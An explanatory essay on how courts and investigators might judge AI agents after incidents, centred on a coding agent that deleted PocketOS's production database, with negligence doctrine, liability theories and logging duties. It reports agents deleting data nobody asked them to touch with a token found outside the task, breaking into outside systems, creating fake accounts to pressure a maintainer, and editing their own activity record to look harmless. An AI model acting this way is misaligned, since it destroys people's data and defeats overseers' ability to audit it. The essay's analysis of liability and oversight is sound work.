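# Judging an AI agent's conduct after an incident: standards of care, replays and logs

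## What has to be decided when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and using software tools with little human supervision. Businesses use agents to write code, run servers and answer customers. When an agent causes a loss, somebody has to decide whether it was bad luck or carelessness, and if it was carelessness, whose. Courts in English-speaking countries have long decided such questions by comparing what happened with what a careful actor would have done in the same situation. The standard of care is the level of care that the law requires, and the comparator is the real or imagined actor used as the yardstick. The comparator for a human defendant is another human, but there are several possible comparators for an agent, and they may imply different standards of care.

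### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

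The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on what the post calls a routine task (it does not quote the instruction) in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before they go live. It found login credentials that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To delete the volume, it used an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data, which Crane says PocketOS did not know. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's servers deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which Crane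 says took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted the backups that PocketOS could see, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

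Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to a message from Crane on 27 April that Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but programs that sent the same request through the API had no such window. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

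Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, for one workspace or one project, and says this token had the widest scope available, but grants that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway presumably knows its own permission system, though it also has a reputation to protect. The narrower tokens reach less of an account but apparently allow the same operations, so a token limited to the live site might still have been able to delete the site's data.

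The agent also had written instructions. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes an interview in which Crane scrolled through the project's rules on screen. The rules prohibited guessing, and prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked. (ServiceNow sells software for supervising agents, and its article ends with a pitch for it.) After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it produced a fluent list of the rules it had broken. That list was an explanation generated after the event, not a record of it, though much of the press coverage treated it as a confession.

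### Four things to prove

Negligence is the branch of law that deals with careless harm. In American law, as Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, set it out, a claimant must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss.

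Duty depends on whom the claimant is suing. In the PocketOS case, that could be the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company, or PocketOS itself if one of the rental firms sues. On causation, the same command would have been only a nuisance if Railway had delayed API deletions as it delayed dashboard ones, and the agent might never have sent it if the token had been somewhere else. A loss can have several causes in this sense, and more than one party can be held responsible for it.

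The recovered backup reduces the damage to an outage, a ruined weekend and some reconciliation work. It doesn't change whether there was a breach, just as a driver who runs a red light has driven badly even if they hit nobody. The law judges breach on what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury.

Breach is the hardest element to establish for agents because it presupposes that somebody could have done better. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) points out that no theory of negligence imposes liability where greater care would not have prevented the harm. Selbst worries that AI will produce many such cases, because errors become statistically certain while no user can foresee the particular one, and that the injured will go uncompensated. The article is about tools that advise a human, such as diagnostic software, where the human often cannot tell a good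 recommendation from a bad one. Breach is easier to assess in the PocketOS case. Nobody could have predicted that command on that afternoon, but a confirmation prompt or a two-day delay would have stopped it.

### The reasonable person

The law does not lower the standard of care for a defendant who was doing their best. The classic English authority is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, from January 1837. Menlove had stacked hay near the boundary of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Over five weeks he received repeated warnings that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack, but the case report suggests this may have made things worse. The hay heated until it caught fire, and the fire destroyed the cottages.

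Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether his client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because a man should not be held liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this. He reasoned that individual judgment varies as much as the length of people's feet, so a rule based on it would be no rule at all. The jury had to ask what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

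Someone defending an agent could repeat Menlove's argument and say that the model did as well as it could on the information it had. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) uses Menlove's case to answer that erratic habits do not excuse a person, and should not excuse an AI model or the humans who handle it. This is a proposal about what the standard should be, addressed mainly to AI researchers, not a report of what any court has held. When the defence in Menlove's case objected that "prudence" was too vague to apply, Tindal replied that juries had always managed to apply it. That reply is weaker for coding agents, because juries have much less experience of prudence in agents than in people.

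"Reasonable" can also mean either what people usually do or what they ought to do, and the two usually, but not always, coincide. In *Blyth v Birmingham*, an 1856 English case about a water company's fire-plugs, Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, "guided upon those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". "Ordinarily" suggests the first meaning. But Alderson also refers to a "prudent and reasonable man", which suggests the second, since people ought to be prudent and often aren't. Rane illustrates the difference with texting while driving, which the average person may occasionally do but the reasonable person does not.

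The choice between the readings could decide the PocketOS case. If most small software firms leave tokens in project files and let agents run commands without approval, then PocketOS behaved normally on the first reading. The second reading allows that a whole trade can be careless, so the judge needs some way to tell when it is.

### The Hand formula

American courts have one such way, from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had shifted the lines around her. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man whose job was to mind her, had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, writing for the federal appeals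 court in New York, put the owner's duty as algebra. Let P be the probability of the accident, L the size of the loss and B the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L.

We can apply the formula to a case like PocketOS with invented numbers. Having a person approve each deletion before it runs costs $10 in staff time and delay. Without that step, each deletion an agent attempts has a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying data worth $200,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 ÷ 5,000 = $40. Since $10 is less than $40, a deployer (the business that puts the agent to work and gives it access) that omits the step is negligent under the formula.

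Small changes to the inputs can change the answer. If the person approving is tired and catches only half of the bad deletions, the step saves $20 and is still worth having. If they catch only one in five, it saves $8 and is not worth having. The answer also depends on which precaution is being judged. Suppose the tool asks for approval of every command, and only one command in fifty is a deletion. Each deletion checked then costs $500 in interruptions, to save $40. A claimant therefore has to name the precaution the firm should have taken, because under the formula a firm can be at fault for having no confirmation step on deletions but not for failing to supervise everything its agent does.

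P is the least certain of the three numbers. With B and L as above, the verdict changes at a probability of 1 in 20,000, and nobody has good figures for how often a given agent deletes the wrong thing on a given task. There is some evidence that the risk was already known. Crane lists earlier cases, including one from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had told it to stop. Crane offers the list as evidence against Cursor, but PocketOS could have read the same reports. Later incidents have further weakened the claim of surprise. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar loss during an even smaller task.

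In the barge case, Hand found that the barge's owner, which was claiming for its own loss, had taken too little care, so the owner had to bear a third of the sinking damages. A court could likewise consider whether PocketOS took enough care in storing its token and arranging its backups. Hand also limited the ruling to daylight working hours and allowed that harbour custom might settle whether a bargee must stay aboard at night. His formula therefore did not wholly displace customary practice, which can also matter when judging an AI agent's conduct.

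### Who needs the answer, and measured against whom

A civil court in the United States or England must decide whether it is more likely than not that a named defendant fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the loss. An insurance adjuster, who settles claims for an insurer, must decide how much to pay, identify a cause that fits the policy's wording, and judge whether the insurer can recover the payment from someone else. Auditors care less about who pays than about whether the controls were adequate and whether the same command would fail today. Courts see the fewest of these disputes. Kamin and Rachlinski noted in 1995 that the vast majority of American cases settle before trial, which leaves most judgments about care to lawyers, their clients and mediators.

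All of them need a comparator, and there are three options. The first is a competent human doing the same job with the same access. The second is a peer model, meaning another AI model that could have been given the same task at the time. The third is the developer's specification, the document in which the company that trained the model states how its models should behave.

Whichever they choose, they will apply it knowing the outcome, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Kamin and Rachlinski ran the standard experiment on this, using Hand's formula. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recording about a city with a new drawbridge. A winter bridge operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting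 before any flood, and 24 percent of them would have hired the operator. The others heard the same evidence as a trial after a flood. They were told to judge only by what the city knew at the time, but 57 percent held that it should have hired an operator.

Part of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made little difference, as 56 percent found the city liable with the warning and 58 percent without it. The study was small, and its subjects were students who decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But many other studies have found hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) cites studies of accounting and auditing decisions, and *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found it among professional judges. The evidence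 on remedies is less settled. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) calls an instruction to jurors promising.

Hindsight can bias each comparison in a different way. People who imagine a competent engineer at PocketOS's keyboard will imagine one who checks what the volume contains, because they already know what it contained. A peer model that predates the incident has no information about it, but the investigator does, and may build a test around the one command that turned out to matter. A later model's training data may include news coverage of the incident. If the standard is the developer's specification, hindsight can affect which rule the investigator applies. A long document full of general advice about caution will nearly always contain a sentence that fits the disaster, and afterward that sentence will seem like the one that mattered.

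Kamin and Rachlinski observed that the methods that had reduced hindsight bias in earlier studies made people state or write down reasons why things might have turned out differently. They suggested a verdict form that would require this. For PocketOS, the list might begin with the possibilities that the volume held only test data, that Railway's servers refused the token, and that the API waited 48 hours before acting. In each case the agent would have sent exactly the same command, but hardly anyone outside the company would have heard about it.

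## Is it the agent's conduct that is judged, or that of the people behind it?

Nobody can sue the agent that deleted PocketOS's data. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American law treats an AI system as property, so it owes no duties. Idaho and Utah have also ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, in 2022 and 2024. A claimant therefore has to connect what the agent did to a person or a company. They can argue that a company was careless in building or using the agent, that the company should answer for the agent as it would for an employee, or that the agent was a defective product. What a reasonable agent would have done is the legal test only if the court treats the agent like an employee. Under the other two arguments, it is at most evidence of whether the company was careless or the product was defective.

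### The company's own carelessness

The clearest ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim over an airfare decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused the refund. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

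Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. The standard of care he applied required the company to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate. He didn't ask what a reasonable chatbot or clerk would have said. Air Canada supplied no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and Rivers based his finding of a lack of care almost entirely on the wrong answer.

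A journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) called the case apparently the first of its kind. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that one ground was how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood the output. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the order as finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could get facts wrong.

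Another ground for the ruling was that Walters had not shown a lack of care. The judge again compared OpenAI with a company, asking what procedures a reasonable publisher in its position would have used. Walters offered no evidence on that and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who said the company led its industry in reducing such errors. The judge would not treat releasing an error-prone system as negligence in itself.

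So a wrong answer was nearly enough to prove carelessness in British Columbia but far from enough in Georgia. The cases don't strictly conflict, because they involved different torts and a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. The warnings also explain part of the difference. But warnings matter less when a system acts instead of talking. A journalist can check a summary before printing it, whereas the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had no chance to check the deletion and had probably never seen a warning about the agent.

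Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest defence of judging the company. It concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models inside most current agents. Suppose a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model looks it up in a database that its developer attached, finds "yes", and the user falls ill. Even if the model had every reason to trust the database, its good behaviour should not excuse a developer who was careless in choosing it. Or suppose a user wants instructions for a chemical weapon and tells the model a convincing story about defending against one. Even if the model checks the story as thoroughly as a reasonable person would, the developer may still have been careless in failing to monitor what the user was typing.

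An agent can also do something no competent person would do even though its developer tested it thoroughly. In a negligence case, then, the agent's conduct can be strong evidence of whether the company took enough care, but it isn't conclusive. If rival agents stop and ask before deleting a live database, the developer of one that doesn't will have to explain why. The same fact counts for less against a deployer who chose a well-regarded agent and couldn't test it.

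In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) says that taking care requires developers to build reliable software and tell users how to use it safely, and deployers to choose an agent suited to the job and supervise it. He does not think that outperforming humans is enough to rule out negligence, because a doctor might still be negligent for using an outdated system that outperforms doctors when a better one was available. He also does not think that performing worse than a competitor's system proves negligence.

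Herbosch thinks existing tort law can handle AI agents with modest refinements, but his ideal law goes beyond negligence. He argues for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, when the victim never chose to rely on the agent, because such victims can do little to protect themselves. He exempts deployers from strict liability because he thinks their responsibility should depend on how much they knew about the agent. The rental firms would be hard to classify under his rule, since they chose PocketOS but not its coding agent.

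### The defence that nobody could have foreseen it

A developer sued over the PocketOS deletion would probably argue that nobody could have predicted that an agent would use a web-domain token to delete a storage volume. In American law, a defendant is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm, so the claim would fail if the court agreed.

Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise harm. This argument works well in the PocketOS case if the category is "a coding agent destroys data it can reach", but badly if it is "an agent uses a domain token to delete a volume and its backups". Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk broadly and defendants to describe it narrowly, and warns that different judges could reach different conclusions about the same accident.

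Herbosch's reply also relies on an outdated assumption. He wrote about "weak" AI, which does specific tasks and so causes predictable kinds of harm, and he conceded that this could change as agents grow more autonomous. Current agents run on models that will attempt nearly any task, so there is no obvious limit to the kinds of harm a general office assistant could cause. But the range is narrower in a particular deployment, because an agent can only damage what it can reach, and the deployer can usually find out what that is. PocketOS says it did not know what its token could do, but a court would also ask whether it should have known.

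Abungu adds that the doubt should be resolved in the claimant's favour because developers should not benefit from unpredictability they engineered. Abungu argues that agents are opaque because developers chose performance over systems that people can inspect and predict. Courts should therefore accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and causation. Developers could fairly answer that they did not choose opacity, because nobody has built an inspectable system of similar ability, and that their real choice was whether to release the agent at all. A court can still assess the decision to release something unpredictable. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury in the United States, so it would not help anyone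 who lost data or bookings.

It also leaves open who pays. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) grants that a broad view of foreseeability can show that somebody owed a duty, but points out that it can't divide the blame among several parties. Everyone involved in the PocketOS deletion, including PocketOS itself, could have foreseen that coding agents sometimes delete things.

California has barred a related defence. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section comes from Assembly Bill 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 as Chapter 672 of that year's statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents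 the bill partly as a response to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, but the definition of AI, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to cover agents of every kind.

The statute leaves defendants other defences. Its next subsection, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets them present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A developer in California therefore cannot argue "the agent did it, not us", which is more or less what Air Canada argued, but can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm, or that the customer left a dangerous token unsecured. The statute apparently wouldn't restrict Railway's defence at all, because Railway hosted PocketOS's data and carried out the agent's command but had not developed, modified or used the agent.

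### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Several scholars want to extend this rule to AI, so that developers and users would pay whenever an agent did something that would count as negligent in a person. A court would then have to judge the agent's own conduct by that standard.

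The proposal's main attraction is that it would close a gap in negligence law. American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931, a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit, and the court did not let it recover from the accountants in negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer who carelessly builds a sales agent that defrauds a customer is in the same legal position as those accountants. If the agent's fraud counted as the developer's fraud, the customer could recover.

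The financial-loss rule could decide much of a PocketOS lawsuit. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS but presumably none with Anthropic or Cursor. A court might dismiss their claims against those companies for lost business without ever asking whether anyone had been careless. (Whether deleted data counts as damaged property, which might get around the rule, is a separate argument.)

Ramakrishnan nevertheless rejects vicarious liability as the main route. In one example, a company has two chatbots on the same website. A user's conversation with one of them shows a risk of suicide. A week later the user asks the other for information that could help with an attempt, and gets it. The second chatbot had no information about the earlier conversation, so it was not negligent and the company is not vicariously liable. If the user had gone back to the first chatbot, the company might have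 been liable. Yet which chatbot answered shouldn't matter, because either way the company could have noticed the risk and acted on it across all its models.

It is also unclear what the agent should be compared with. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, they will make errors at the same rate as the model, so comparing it with doctors will never show that it was negligent. If an agent is compared with other AI systems, somebody has to decide whether to use those with the same architecture, computing budget, surrounding software or job. Ramakrishnan sees no sensible way to choose, and makes the same objection to proposals, such as Mihailis Diamantis's, to compare accident rates. This seems too pessimistic for a case like PocketOS, where an investigator could at least list the coding models on sale that week, but the objection is much more convincing for an assistant that runs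 somebody's whole house.

### The agent as a defective product

A claimant in a product case has to prove that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless. It is still unclear whether claimants in the United States can bring such a case over an AI agent. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, though Herbosch expects courts to treat agents as products. American courts often test a design by asking whether a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost. If another agent would have stopped and asked, that is evidence that such a design was possible. Because the test is about the design, it is irrelevant whether the agent in question did its best.

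The focus on design misses some cases. Suppose a developer's employees are meant to review suspicious use of a model and fail to notice an attack in progress. If nothing is wrong with the model's design, a product liability claim has little basis, but a negligence claim can be based on the employees' failure. Product liability also generally covers only what a company has sold or distributed, which leaves out agents that companies only use internally.

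The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and the moment it left the manufacturer's control, which may be late if the developer keeps updating its model. A product is not defective just because a better one becomes available.

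That test keeps the core of the one in the 1985 directive, which the new directive replaces. Ramakrishnan cites the 1985 test as an improvement on American tests based on what the buyer expects. In a 1998 American case, the court dismissed a claim by a victim of a fertiliser bomb, partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The European wording lets a court consider what the victim could expect. Under it, an agent's conduct is likely to be the main evidence of a defect, since people may well be entitled to expect that an agent won't delete things nobody asked it to delete. PocketOS could not claim under the new directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. But someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could have a claim, helped by the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions.

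No US federal statute in force in late 2026 determines who pays when an AI agent causes a loss. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on product liability principles, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. The president has opposed state AI laws and, in a December 2025 executive order, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so AB 316 stands unless a court or Congress displaces it.

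### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao's article proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which sounds like a test of the agent's behaviour but is really a test of its design. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which each person's plans fit with the other's and each adjusts to what the other does. Yao does not think that AI systems share plans in this sense, only that people treat them as if they did and relax their supervision. A developer would meet the standard of care by building in four things:

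- Confirmation gates: before doing anything irreversible, expensive, legally significant or harmful to outsiders, the agent describes the step and waits for approval.
- Transparency about knowledge: the interface shows sources and uncertainty whenever someone may rely on the output.
- Checks during the task: the system verifies at intervals that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
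- Logging: whoever controls the records keeps them in a form that shows tampering.

Yao applies the standard to four cases. In one, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and by morning it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses their own methods, and would first blame the companies that let it make such a commitment without approval. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent authority to spend. In another case, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers filed invented precedents from ChatGPT. Yao would divide the blame there according to whether the interface made the uncertainty plain.

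The remaining two involve agents that strayed further. In one, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and its operator reportedly never reviewed the post. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent, and whether the developer had let it publish without a review step. The other is a hypothetical based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, in which a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm. Yao likens this to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for abandoning the job to do something else, for which the employer is not liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective product. Courts may never test that reasoning on the original facts, because the company agreed to settle several of the suits in January 2026.

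Comparing the agent to an employee on a frolic excuses the user but leaves the victim with nobody to sue. The victim could still sue the employee, but an agent cannot be sued and has no money. Product liability could supply a defendant, but only if a court accepts that the agent is a product, which American courts have not settled.

Yao's scheme identifies the fault in the PocketOS case fairly clearly. A person had set a task, and a chain of steps apparently connected that task to the deletion, so the deletion was an unauthorised means to an authorised end and not a frolic. Because the deletion was dangerous and nobody confirmed it, the fault is a missing confirmation step. Cursor could have built that step, Railway could have built it into its API, and PocketOS could have required approval for such commands. Yao lists developers, tool providers and deployers as possible defendants but does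 not say how to choose among them when each could have required confirmation.

Judges can check whether a gate exists without understanding machine learning, as Yao also argues, but it is harder for them to decide whether the gate was good enough. Yao wants safeguards "proportionate" to the risk, and accepts that users may get into the habit of approving everything. A court would again have to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents, as in Hand's formula. A developer could also include all four features and still sell an agent that behaves badly.

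### How far the agent's conduct can prove the company's fault

Mukherjee and Chang examine the agent's conduct to assess whether the people behind it were at fault. Their method, Operational Agency, uses the AI system's observable features as evidence. It treats the goals the system pursues as evidence of human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. A diagram of who and what influenced the outcome then helps the court divide responsibility.

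Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer had rewarded the system in training for bypassing copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of intent. A vaguer goal, such as keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, might suggest recklessness or negligence when it leads to harm.

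Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a company can't call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted it. This is persuasive when earlier tests or logs had shown the same risk, but less so when the warning appears in the agent's log seconds before the damage. Nobody at Anthropic or PocketOS could have read such a warning in time, so the real complaint would be that no system was monitoring for it. Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model learned from its training data as a source of foresight. Since that data covers much of the internet, almost any accident would become foreseeable, and they admit that courts would have to work out the limits.

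Using a company's records this way could also discourage it from keeping them. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits will make developers less willing to investigate and disclose their models' risks, and so thinks tort law cannot replace regulation.

Ramakrishnan proposes a more limited use of the agent's conduct. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. American negligence law already allows a similar inference from some accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The proposal would ease the problem Walters had of proving, from outside the industry, what careful companies do. It fits the PocketOS deletion quite well, since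 the agent destroyed a live database that nobody had asked it to touch. Cursor or Anthropic would answer that the agent had a working token and a fault to fix, and that deleting a volume is sometimes the right repair. To call the deletion a malfunction, the claimant would have to say what a properly working agent would have done instead.

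## What record does an agent leave, and can its stated reasons be believed?

To work out what a properly working agent would have done, investigators need to know what information the actual agent had. They can find this in the behavioural log, which stores the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. A tool call is a command the model sends to other software, such as a search or a deletion. The reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before or between its actions.

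Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a long task outgrows that limit, the software running the agent replaces it with a summary so that the agent can continue, which engineers call compaction. Several companies usually hold parts of the log:

| Part of the log | Who usually holds it | What can go wrong with it | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
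|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The tool's maker holds the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model); the deployer holds its own rules and the task | Both edit their text and may keep only the latest version | The task, and any limits on it |
| Chain of thought | The developer; customers may see only a summary | Companies shorten it, hide it or delete it on a schedule | The reasons the model wrote down before acting |
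| Tool calls and results | The tool's maker or the deployer | Software cuts off long results, or stores the command without the reply | What the agent did, and what information it had |
| Permissions | The deployer, and the companies whose systems the agent could enter | People revoke passwords and tighten settings straight after an incident | What the agent could reach, and who had allowed it |
| Model version and sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the choice of words) | The developer and the tool's maker | One product name can cover several versions, and developers retire old models | Which model acted, and so which one to test |
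| Compaction summaries | The tool's maker | Software may discard the history that a summary replaces | Which facts and warnings the model still had when it acted |
| Logs of outside systems | Hosting companies, network operators and victims | Old entries expire, and an agent with access can alter them | Whether the agent's own log is accurate and complete |

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS would each hold part of the record. Without the instruction given to the agent, outsiders have only Crane's word that nobody asked for a deletion. A copy of the token's settings from that Friday would show what the token could do, but not how clearly Railway had offered tokens with narrower permissions.

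METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has listed what independent investigators of such incidents need. According to The Decoder, the list includes being able to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. A car rental firm with a complaint against PocketOS would not have any of these at the start.

### Records the agent did not write

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access switched on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's general monitoring had detected unusual network traffic, according to Scientific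 American's *AI agents went rogue again*. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the visible record was no longer reliable.

By contrast, Anthropic found from its own transcripts in the same month that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed. Without the transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

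But logs can be stored without being read. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a break-in. The search covered about 141,000 runs and missed a batch that contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, so Anthropic depended on its own model to find its models' misconduct.

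### How a log can show tampering

Whoever holds a log may have a reason to change it, which is why Yao's standard would require records that show tampering. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

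hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here mₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. To get each new fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose the log has three entries, coded as numbers, and the chain starts from 0:

- The agent reads a token (12): 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the fingerprint is 12.
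- The agent sends a delete command (45): 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so the fingerprint is 28.
- The server confirms the deletion (30): 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, so the fingerprint is 24.

If somebody changes the second entry from 45 to 46, its fingerprint becomes 29 and the third entry's fingerprint becomes 31. Anyone who had written down the original final fingerprint, 24, would know that the log had changed. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the third entry from 30 to 23 brings the final fingerprint back to 24. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can find a substitute like that in practice.

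Even with a good hash function, a company that controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. So that outsiders can detect this, the company has to regularly send one of them the latest fingerprint, and it can still rewrite anything added since the last one it sent. A hash chain also can't show that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it, or recover a chain of thought that nobody stored.

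### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (roughly, the companies that develop the systems) and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

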